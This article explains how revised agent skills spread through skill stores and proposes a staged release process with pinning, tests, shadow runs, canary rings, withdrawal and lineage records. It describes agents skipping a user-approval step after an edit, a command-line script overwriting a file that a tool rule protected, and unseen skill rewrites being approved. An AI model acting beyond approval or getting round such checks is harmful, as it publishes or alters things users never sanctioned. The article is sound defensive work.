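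Some skills contain commands that run before the model reads the skill. Claude Code can run such commands while it prepares a skill's text, according to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of how agent programs manage skills. An edit to a text file can then cause code to run without the model deciding to run it.

### Copies, bundles and shared libraries

Many developers copy a skill into their project by hand or with a single command, and later changes in the store don't reach that copy unless they copy the skill again. Most apparently don't. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched skills in GitHub projects with their originals on a public registry called skills.sh and found 2,462 reused software-engineering skills. About three quarters were nearly exact copies, and 53% never changed after the developer added them. Of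 these unchanged skills, 40% had an original that its author later updated.

Editing a copy didn't usually make it match the original again either. In 689 cases both the copy and the original had changed, and 62% of those copies had diverged instead of incorporating the new version.

Copying a skill effectively pins its version, even if nobody intended that. A bad revision would reach few of these projects quickly, but a fix would spread just as slowly. Deleting a skill from its source also leaves the copies in place, as McAfee found with the signature files on its customers' own servers. The study covers public projects, though, and provides little evidence about skills that a company distributes to its staff or that an agent program updates by itself.

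Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can also receive skills in plugins. A plugin may include hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) and settings for outside tools. Bundling helps keep the parts compatible, but it also means one update can change both instructions and code. If the program installs plugin updates automatically, the user may not notice either change.

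A shared library can spread a revision fastest, because agents read from it directly and may use the new version on their next task. Some research systems also let agents revise the library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, describes SkillClaw, which improves shared skills using records of many users' sessions. Xia and colleagues warn that a fix learned from one task may not suit others and can spread a regression to other agents. Of the three routes, the shared library most resembles CrowdStrike's rule files or Cloudflare's feature file.

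### What a revision does to an agent

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on revised skills. They started with 3,159 skills that had at least two versions, from 856 public repositories. The first and last versions differed in 2,608 of them, and 55% of those revisions added or deleted a rule or step.

From these, the researchers chose revisions that had added a rule naming a particular command, file or identifier. A language model wrote a request that needed the rule without mentioning it, and other models then answered using either the old or the new version of the skill. One revision to a note-taking skill added an instruction to read a certain index file. None of the 80 answers from 16 models named that file with the old version, while 43 did with the new one.

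Across those 16 models, all of which anyone can download, the share of answers that followed an added rule rose by 41 percentage points on average. Five commercial models gained about as much. But an answer counted as following the rule if it merely contained the right name, so the researchers also gave four agents 80 tasks to carry out in isolated copies of the repositories:

| Model behind the agent | Took the required action with the old skill | With the new skill |
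|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

Most of these revisions changed more than one line, so the researchers isolated the new rule's effect by adding only that rule to some old skills. In single answers, this produced about two thirds of the gain. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

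The revisions often improved the work too. People who did not know which model or version they were judging rated the final result correct 10 percentage points more often with the new skill, on average across three agents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gain was six points, which could be chance with so few tasks. Holding back every revision would therefore hold back improvements as well.

However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit of revisions, because every request needed the new rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later changes to the relevant parts of these projects would have needed it. Agents also sometimes applied a new rule where it did not apply. On requests that did not need the rule, six models mentioned its command or file 2 to 6 percentage points more often than before.

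Deleting a rule had nearly as large an effect as adding one. On eight models, it reduced the share of answers that followed the rule by 27 to 33 points. If somebody tidying up the release-notes skill removed the third step by mistake, agents would presumably publish more drafts that the user had never seen. The experiment doesn't show how many more, because it includes relatively few prohibitions and rules about permission, the rules whose loss could do the most harm, and its automatic check could not easily grade them.

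Token use would have been a poor warning sign. The new skill clearly changed what the four agents did, but it changed each agent's average number of tokens per task by no more than 3%, too little to distinguish from chance. By comparison, having a skill's instructions in the prompt at all added 37% to 57% to the tokens per task.

One successful trial is also not good evidence that a revision is safe. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, the average gain in required actions fell by about half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the new version in 88% of runs, so a tester could be looking at one of the other 12%, in which the revision played no part.

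A developer may also test a skill on one model while its users run another. Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in how much older and newer models gained from a new rule. However, *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cites an evaluation in which using a mismatched model reduced task performance by 15%. Both findings can be true, since following a rule that names a file is easier than carrying out a whole task. Anthropic wrote a length limit in Claude Code for one model but also sent it to older ones, which suggests that the risk of a mismatch deserves attention.

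### Why skills change, and who tests them

Huang and colleagues collected 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits, or saved changes, from GitHub. They used a language model to label the changes in a smaller group of frequently revised skills. Its labels for why each change was made matched human labels 84% of the time. About half the changes were meant to improve a skill that already worked. Others corrected mistakes or adapted the skill to changes in the tools it relied on.

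In the full collection, 83% of revisions came within a week of the previous one, which Huang and colleagues interpret as developers responding to early use. This is a sensible way to improve a skill that one person uses, but when a store sends every revision to everyone, the whole fleet ends up testing it.

Huang and colleagues found that 35% of skills tell the agent to check its own work. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, found such steps in 74% of the software-engineering skills they collected from four marketplaces. The samples and definitions differ, and skills for programmers may be more likely to end by running tests. Both figures concern checks the agent makes during a task, so they don't show whether anybody tried a revision before releasing it.

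A store shouldn't assume that a change is safe because it's described as a security fix, so these changes need such a trial too. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on 876 changes that developers had made to improve security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15% of the changes and more after 12.5%. For Snyk's scanner, the figures were 11% and 7%. In most cases the count stayed the same, though this doesn't prove that most of the changes failed, because scanners can miss a real improvement.

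Version numbers don't help much either. Of the four marketplaces Cao and colleagues examined, only ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, supplied version histories. There, 969 software-engineering skills had a single version, 12 had more than 20, and the maximum was 72. Some long histories reflected real development, but others were repeated releases with no substantive change. A skill with one version might be finished, abandoned or new.

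The marketplaces check skills, but mostly for other problems. ClawHub uses two security scanners, and at least one of them marked 48% of the software-engineering skills as suspicious. It also uses a language model to check, for example, whether a skill requests more access than its purpose requires. SkillHub and SkillNet also rate skills on qualities such as clarity and completeness. A revision that sends agents to the wrong file could pass all of these checks, just as CrowdStrike's faulty rule passed its validator.

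A skill can be tested before agents can use it, at least when it contains code. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental ByteDance agent that writes its own skills, runs any tests that come with them in an isolated environment, and adds a skill to its library only after those tests pass. Skills that consist only of text get weaker checks, such as whether they seem to work when an agent runs them. Huang and colleagues found scripts in only 15% of skills, so most are closer to the text-only kind.

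Lin and colleagues also report that, on 75 tasks, skills written by people raised the success rates of four agents by 11 to 14 percentage points. This compares agents with and without skills, so it does not show how much a particular update is worth.

### Controls in current products

Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems in October 2026, using the suppliers' documentation and, in some cases, their code. They concluded that six could install or update skills in a controlled way through channels that used review, version pinning or user confirmation, though not every skill may go through such a channel. The version of Microsoft's Agent Framework they assessed could load skills from a source but had no update channel of its own.

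Five of the systems show how much the controls vary:

| Product | How it can accept a revised skill | Tests of the skill's effect | Record of what ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Controlled release after an evaluation | Optional | The skill, but not its revision |
| OpenAI Codex | Reviewed plugin release | Optional | The skill, but not its revision |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | User selects proposed changes to instructions | Not found | The text that the agent loaded |
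| Hermes Agent | Approval by a person, if switched on | Not found | Partial |
| OpenClaw | Validation on saving, with no review before use | Not found | Partial |

These entries mostly describe what the products can do if someone configures them to. A team could use Claude Code or Codex without ever running the optional tests.

The last column matters if, for example, ten agents start making the same mistake and engineers want to know whether all ten had the new version of a skill. The Claude Code and Codex records that Xia and colleagues examined could identify the skill but not the revision, so engineers would need to find the revision another way. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a better record, a lockfile that pins each skill to a version and stores a fingerprint of its contents.

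Codex users can switch off a bad skill, while OpenClaw keeps a version history and can undo a change. Both controls help someone who already knows which skill is at fault, but neither is a kill switch that a store could use to disable one revision for every agent that has it.

Xia and colleagues also tested the approval step in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Hermes kept proposed changes separate from the skill in use. When a tester approved a malformed version, Hermes rejected it and kept the old one, which is how a last known good copy should work. But the preview failed whenever a proposal rewrote the whole skill, valid or not. Hermes still installed a valid rewrite if the tester approved it, so a person could approve a complete rewrite without seeing it.

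## Release rules for a shared skill store

Some skill systems review a revision carefully and then release it to everyone at once. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes a company library where the reviewer sees a fixed version, every file in it and what has changed since the last one. When the reviewer approves it, everyone who uses the skill gets the update automatically. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a research system of the same name that learns from many users' sessions, tests revisions overnight and sends those that pass to all its agents for the next day. CrowdStrike released its July 2024 rules in much the same way, checking them and then sending them to the whole fleet at once.

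A store could instead take each revision through seven steps. In the table, "published" means a supplier documents the step, though its customers may not follow it. "Research" means a paper proposes the step or reports trying it, and "inferred" means the step follows from the outages at CrowdStrike, Google and the other suppliers.

| Step | What the store does with a revision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
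| Fixed version | Gives it a number and a fingerprint | Published |
| Permissions | Compares what the old and new versions can do, and asks for consent if the new one can do more | Review published; renewed consent inferred |
| Tests | Runs the same tasks with the new version, the old one and no skill | Published in part; research |
| Trial without real effects | Records the new version's actions without letting them touch real systems | Research |
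| Canary | Gives it to 1% of agents, covering every model and set of tools | Staged release from research; choice of agents inferred |
| Wider rings | Moves to 5%, 25% and then all agents | Inferred |
| Withdrawal | Restores the old version, ends affected sessions and traces what agents learned from the new one | Restoring published; the rest mostly inferred |

Suppose every agent has version 4 of the release-notes skill, which tells it to show the user a draft before publishing. A developer writes version 5, which adds an instruction to post the draft in the team's chat. While tidying the text, the developer accidentally deletes the instruction to show the user the draft.

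### Fixing the version and comparing permissions

The store first freezes version 5 so that every later test uses the same files. GitHub (2026) offers a tool for this, gh skill. Publishers can make a release immutable, so that even an administrator cannot alter it, and users can pin a skill to that release. The tool also writes the skill's source and fingerprint into SKILL.md, so any copy includes a record of its origin. GitHub does not verify the skills, so an immutable release can still be faulty.

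None of this helps an agent that asks for the newest version. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* warns that if a request doesn't specify a version, anyone in the workspace who uploads a new one immediately changes what production agents run. GitHub's tool also takes the latest release by default, or the current state of the repository if it has no releases, according to *gh skill install*. OpenAI's API records a default version separately from the latest one, which should let a store upload version 5 while agents keep getting version 4.

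A fingerprint covers only the skill's own folder. If version 5 told agents to follow a style guide on a web page, anyone who edited that page would change the agents' behaviour without changing the fingerprint. The store should copy such pages into the folder.

Someone other than the developer then needs to read the changes. Anthropic recommends this in its enterprise guide, but its company library publishes an owner's submissions without review.

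Version 5 needs access to the chat service, which version 4 did not need. Each organisation should agree to that access before its agents receive the update, because an automatic update could otherwise give an agent new powers that nobody approved.

A skill's list of tools does not reliably show what the skill can do. Xia and colleagues found that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI use this list to approve tools in advance, while Deep Agents, an open-source agent program from LangChain, showed it to the model but did not change any permissions. When they set a rule in Deep Agents to protect a file, the rule stopped the agent's file-editing tool, but a script run from the command line still overwrote the file. Requiring approval for every command closed that route. A store's operators should therefore try forbidden actions in each agent program the store supplies, by every route they can think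 of.

The permission check would reveal the chat access but not the missing instruction, since an agent needs no new permission to skip a step.

### Testing against the old version and no skill

The store next runs the same tasks with version 5, with version 4 and with no skill. It includes version 4 because a revision can be worse than the previous version but still better than no skill. Lin and colleagues' agent solved 47% of 75 tasks without skills and 60% with skills written by people. If revising those skills had lowered the success rate to 53%, the agent would still have done better with them than without skills.

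Anthropic tells companies to require three to five sample requests for each skill, including some that should not trigger it. It also recommends testing the skill alone and alongside others, on every model the company uses. These tests should catch crude faults but can miss intermittent ones. If agents using version 5 of a skill published an unseen draft in one run out of five, five test runs would miss the problem about a third of the time, while 20 would miss it about 1% of the time. Every instruction that requires permission or forbids something should have its own test with at least 20 runs, and a single failure should block the release.

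Some systems use a separate program to decide which skills to offer an agent. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026), which describes such a system in production, recommends updating the offering rule whenever someone changes the conditions under which a skill refuses to run. Tests then check that the two agree, including when data is missing or out of date. CrowdStrike had no such check between its definitions file and its sensor.

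*SkillClaw* claims that its shared collection "does not degrade over time" because the system accepts only improvements. This claim is too strong, since the tests may measure the wrong thing or give a good result by chance. If 100 useless revisions each had a 5% chance of looking better than the old version, the system would accept about five of them.

A skill can also get worse when the model changes. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes testing skills against each model version and blocking the release if the skills follow their specifications less reliably than before.

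### Trial runs without real effects

In a *shadow run*, the new version works on real tasks alongside the old one, but only the old one acts. The store records what the new version would have done.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that handled objects, over six rounds of upgrades. Shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that tests in an isolated environment missed. When the robot installed every upgrade directly, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the full set of checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Losing about five percentage points may be reasonable to keep a robot safe, but it would be a large loss for a skill that only formats text. The researchers built faults into the upgrades, so the results don't show how often real revisions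 are unsafe.

Shadow runs are harder with a language-model agent, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If version 5 posts a draft and waits for comments, a shadow run stops there, since nobody has seen the draft. The store can keep the run going by giving the agent a disposable copy of the repository and a dummy chat that sends prepared replies. Version 5 would then publish to the copy without asking anyone. An automatic check could catch this by looking for a publishing command with no user approval before it.

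### A canary among 10,000 agents

Suppose the store supplies 10,000 agents, each does 20 tasks a day, and every task uses the skill. A 1% ring has 100 agents and completes 2,000 tasks a day. If a revision causes an obvious and otherwise very rare failure in 1% of tasks, at least one failure has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300 tasks, which take the ring under four hours. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 67% takes about 3,700 tasks in each group, or nearly two days.

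Larger rings are faster:

| Ring | Agents | Tasks per day | Time for 300 tasks | Time for 3,700 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,000 | 3.6 hours | 44 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 10,000 | 43 minutes | 9 hours |
| 25% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 9 minutes | 1.8 hours |

For the small drop, a larger ring does not necessarily do more harm. The store needs 3,700 tasks with either ring, and three extra failures per 100 tasks adds up to about 110 extra failures. The small ring is safer for severe faults and for harm that users report only the next day. The store could therefore keep version 5 in the 1% ring for four hours to look for severe faults, then measure smaller declines in the 5% ring.

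The store can also shorten the wait by using a larger control group, since thousands of agents still have version 4. With ten times as many tasks in the control group, the canary needs only about 2,000 tasks, which takes one day in the 1% ring.

These times are too short if one agent's tasks tend to succeed or fail together, as they probably do when they involve the same user, repository and tools. If a fault breaks every task for one agent in 100, instead of one task in 100 for every agent, a random canary of 100 agents has only a 63% chance of including an affected agent, however long it runs.

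Correlation between results from the same agent also makes the small drop harder to measure. If the correlation is 0.01, the 1% ring needs nearly three days instead of two. If it is 0.1, even an unlimited number of tasks from 100 agents would provide no more information than 1,000 independent tasks. The store then has to add agents, and the 5% ring would take about 31 hours.

To reduce this problem, each agent can use version 4 for half its tasks and version 5 for the rest, so that differences between agents largely cancel out. However, an agent that remembers earlier tasks might carry habits from one version to the other.

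The canary should include every common combination of model and agent program. With three models and four programs there are 12 combinations, so a canary of 100 agents has about eight for each. Each combination takes nearly two days to complete 300 tasks. Getting an answer sooner requires a larger canary or more tests before release.

Few skills are used in every task. If agents use the release-notes skill in one task out of ten, all these times increase tenfold. A change to the skill's description also requires counting the tasks in which agents wrongly loaded the skill.

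### Watching outcomes and irreversible actions

An agent with a bad skill rarely crashes. It usually finishes its task and may report success, so the store has to monitor outcomes that the agent doesn't report. The store could count how often users undo the agent's work, or how often tests fail after the agent edits code. For version 5, the most useful number would be how many release notes agents published without a user's approval.

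The store can compare versions only if it records which one each agent used. Anthropic's skills API has no usage analytics, so its guide tells customers to log which skills each request includes. They should also log the version number.

Restoring version 4 doesn't retract release notes that customers have already read or emails already sent, and it may not recover deleted files. During the early rings, agents should need approval for any action they can't undo. The agent program has to enforce this, because an edit can remove an approval step that exists only in the skill's text, as happened in version 5.

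Suppose one task in ten ends with an irreversible action. A central team could check the 200 requests a day from the 1% ring, but not the 20,000 a day from the whole fleet. After the canary, the agents' own users would have to approve these actions, about two each a day. If that is still too many, the program could delay messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them.

### Withdrawing a skill

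To withdraw version 5, the store stops offering it and makes version 4 the default again. It then needs to confirm that the canary agents have switched back. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which describes canaries for robots and other physical agents, warns of a careless design that marks a crashed trial as failed but leaves the trial version running. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, rollback worked in 79.8% of cases where the robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Because some rollbacks are likely to fail, the store also needs a way to stop those agents completely.

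OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs can delete a version of a skill, according to OpenAI's reference pages and Anthropic's *Versions* page. Deleting version 5 immediately would make it harder to investigate what went wrong. It is better to block agents from loading it and keep a copy for engineers. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* similarly proposes retiring skills without losing their history.

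Blocking the skill doesn't remove it from sessions that have already loaded it. Xia and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in Claude Code, where a skill can approve certain commands in advance for one turn, but its instructions may stay in the context window after the approval expires. Sending the agent a message to ignore version 5 is unreliable, because the old text remains in context and may already have influenced the agent's plan.

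The safer remedy is to end the session and start a new one without the skill. An agent halfway through moving a database should first reach a safe stopping point without taking any irreversible actions. The new session should begin with a log of completed actions, not the old agent's summary, which might repeat the bad instructions. This matters especially for agents like the one Lin and colleagues built, which compresses its context and saves its state between sessions.

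### Tracing what came from the skill

Agents may also have learned from version 5. Lin and colleagues' agent keeps notes about each skill and uses them in later tasks. In SkillClaw, mistakes made with version 5 could influence the revision of a different skill.

A withdrawn revision can affect even agents that never used it. *VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects revisions that developers have made to public skills, turns them into general advice, and uses the advice to improve other skills. If the system has no record that developers later withdrew a revision, it could pass the mistake on to other skills. Li describes systems that train skills into the weights of a model or an add-on to it. Engineers can't inspect such a skill as text or edit it without further training.

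The store needs a record of what came from what. For version 5 it might look like this:

```
release-notes, version 5 (withdrawn)
    sessions 311 to 940
        memory note 72: "This team does not review drafts"
        changelog-summary, version 3
            weekly-report, version 6
        training set 14
            model add-on 2
```

With this record, the store can block the memory note, the two skills and the model add-on until someone has tested them. If a derived skill works without the mistake, the store can release it again. For the add-on, engineers would probably have to retrain it without those sessions.

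Current systems keep parts of such a record. Chen and colleagues label each proposed edit as coming from public revisions or from the agent's own experience. Hermes stores fingerprints of a skill before and after a change, but Xia and colleagues found nothing linking them to the proposal or the decision to approve it. They propose recording every skill and version used in each run, which would link version 5 to its sessions.

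If agents constantly learn from one another, records of this kind may eventually link almost every skill to version 5. The store could therefore automatically block only what came directly from the affected sessions, and test more distant descendants before deciding whether to block them. Where no record exists, the store can restore memories and skills from a backup made before version 5 arrived, but it would also lose anything good that agents have learned since then.

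### Limiting the damage

A store can further limit the damage from a faulty update by restricting which organisations receive it, what the agents can do, and how much they can spend.

The store can treat each customer organisation, or *tenant*, separately, so that a revision approved by one does not automatically reach another. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a company can give skills to chosen groups. The documentation presents this as a way to control access, but a company could also use it for a canary by publishing version 5 as a separate skill for a test group. A skill that one employee shares directly with colleagues can bypass this arrangement, because it updates at their next use without review.

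Each skill should have only the permissions its task requires. The release-notes skill needs to write to one repository and one chat channel. If version 5 has permission only for those, a faulty instruction can't make it send the draft to customers or alter another team's code.

Spending limits stop faults that waste money without causing errors. If version 5 makes each task cost $2 more because the agent keeps repeating a step, that adds $4,000 a day in the 1% ring and $400,000 in the whole fleet. A daily limit of $30 per agent would catch this fault in an agent that runs 20 tasks, which add $40, but it could miss a cheaper fault, so the store should also limit the total extra cost of each new version. Anthropic mentions spending limits for groups on its Enterprise plan, but its page on managing skills doesn't describe limits for a single skill or version.

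Agents may also share an outside service. If a revision makes each of the 10,000 agents send ten extra requests per task, the service receives two million more a day, even though no single agent looks unusual. A limit on total requests from the fleet would protect the service.

### Small stores, urgent fixes and old pins

This procedure takes too long for a small store. If 20 agents do 400 tasks a day between them, detecting the drop from 70% to 67% would take more than 18 days, even with half the agents running each version. Such a store can pin the version, read the changes, run a few tests and let one agent use the revision for a day. That agent would do 20 tasks, which gives a 95% chance of noticing a fault that breaks about one task in seven. The store would miss smaller declines, but they would harm fewer users than in a large store.

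Delay is a stronger objection when the current version is already doing damage. If version 4 writes passwords into public release notes, the store should block it immediately and let agents work without the skill until a correction is ready. The earlier tests without a skill show how well they can manage. The correction can go straight to the 5% ring, where 300 tasks take 43 minutes. If blocking the skill would be dangerous, the store may have to release the correction faster, but it should still run the tests for permissions and irreversible actions first.

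Pinning a skill protects an agent from a bad update but also keeps it on a version with a known fault. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, GitHub's tool skips pinned skills and shows a notice until the user removes the pin. The notice is easy to miss if a program runs the update unattended. A store could give each pin an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, and require the user to test the current version before renewing the pin.

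The store should be able to override a pin by blocking the skill if the pinned version is dangerous. It should not silently replace that version with a newer one, because the user pinned it to avoid untested changes. A block leaves the user without the skill for a while, so the store should block only for serious faults and explain how to get a safe version.

Even a pinned skill can behave differently after the supplier changes the model that reads it, so Anthropic advises companies to repeat their evaluations periodically. A store that tracks model changes can rerun the evaluations the same day.
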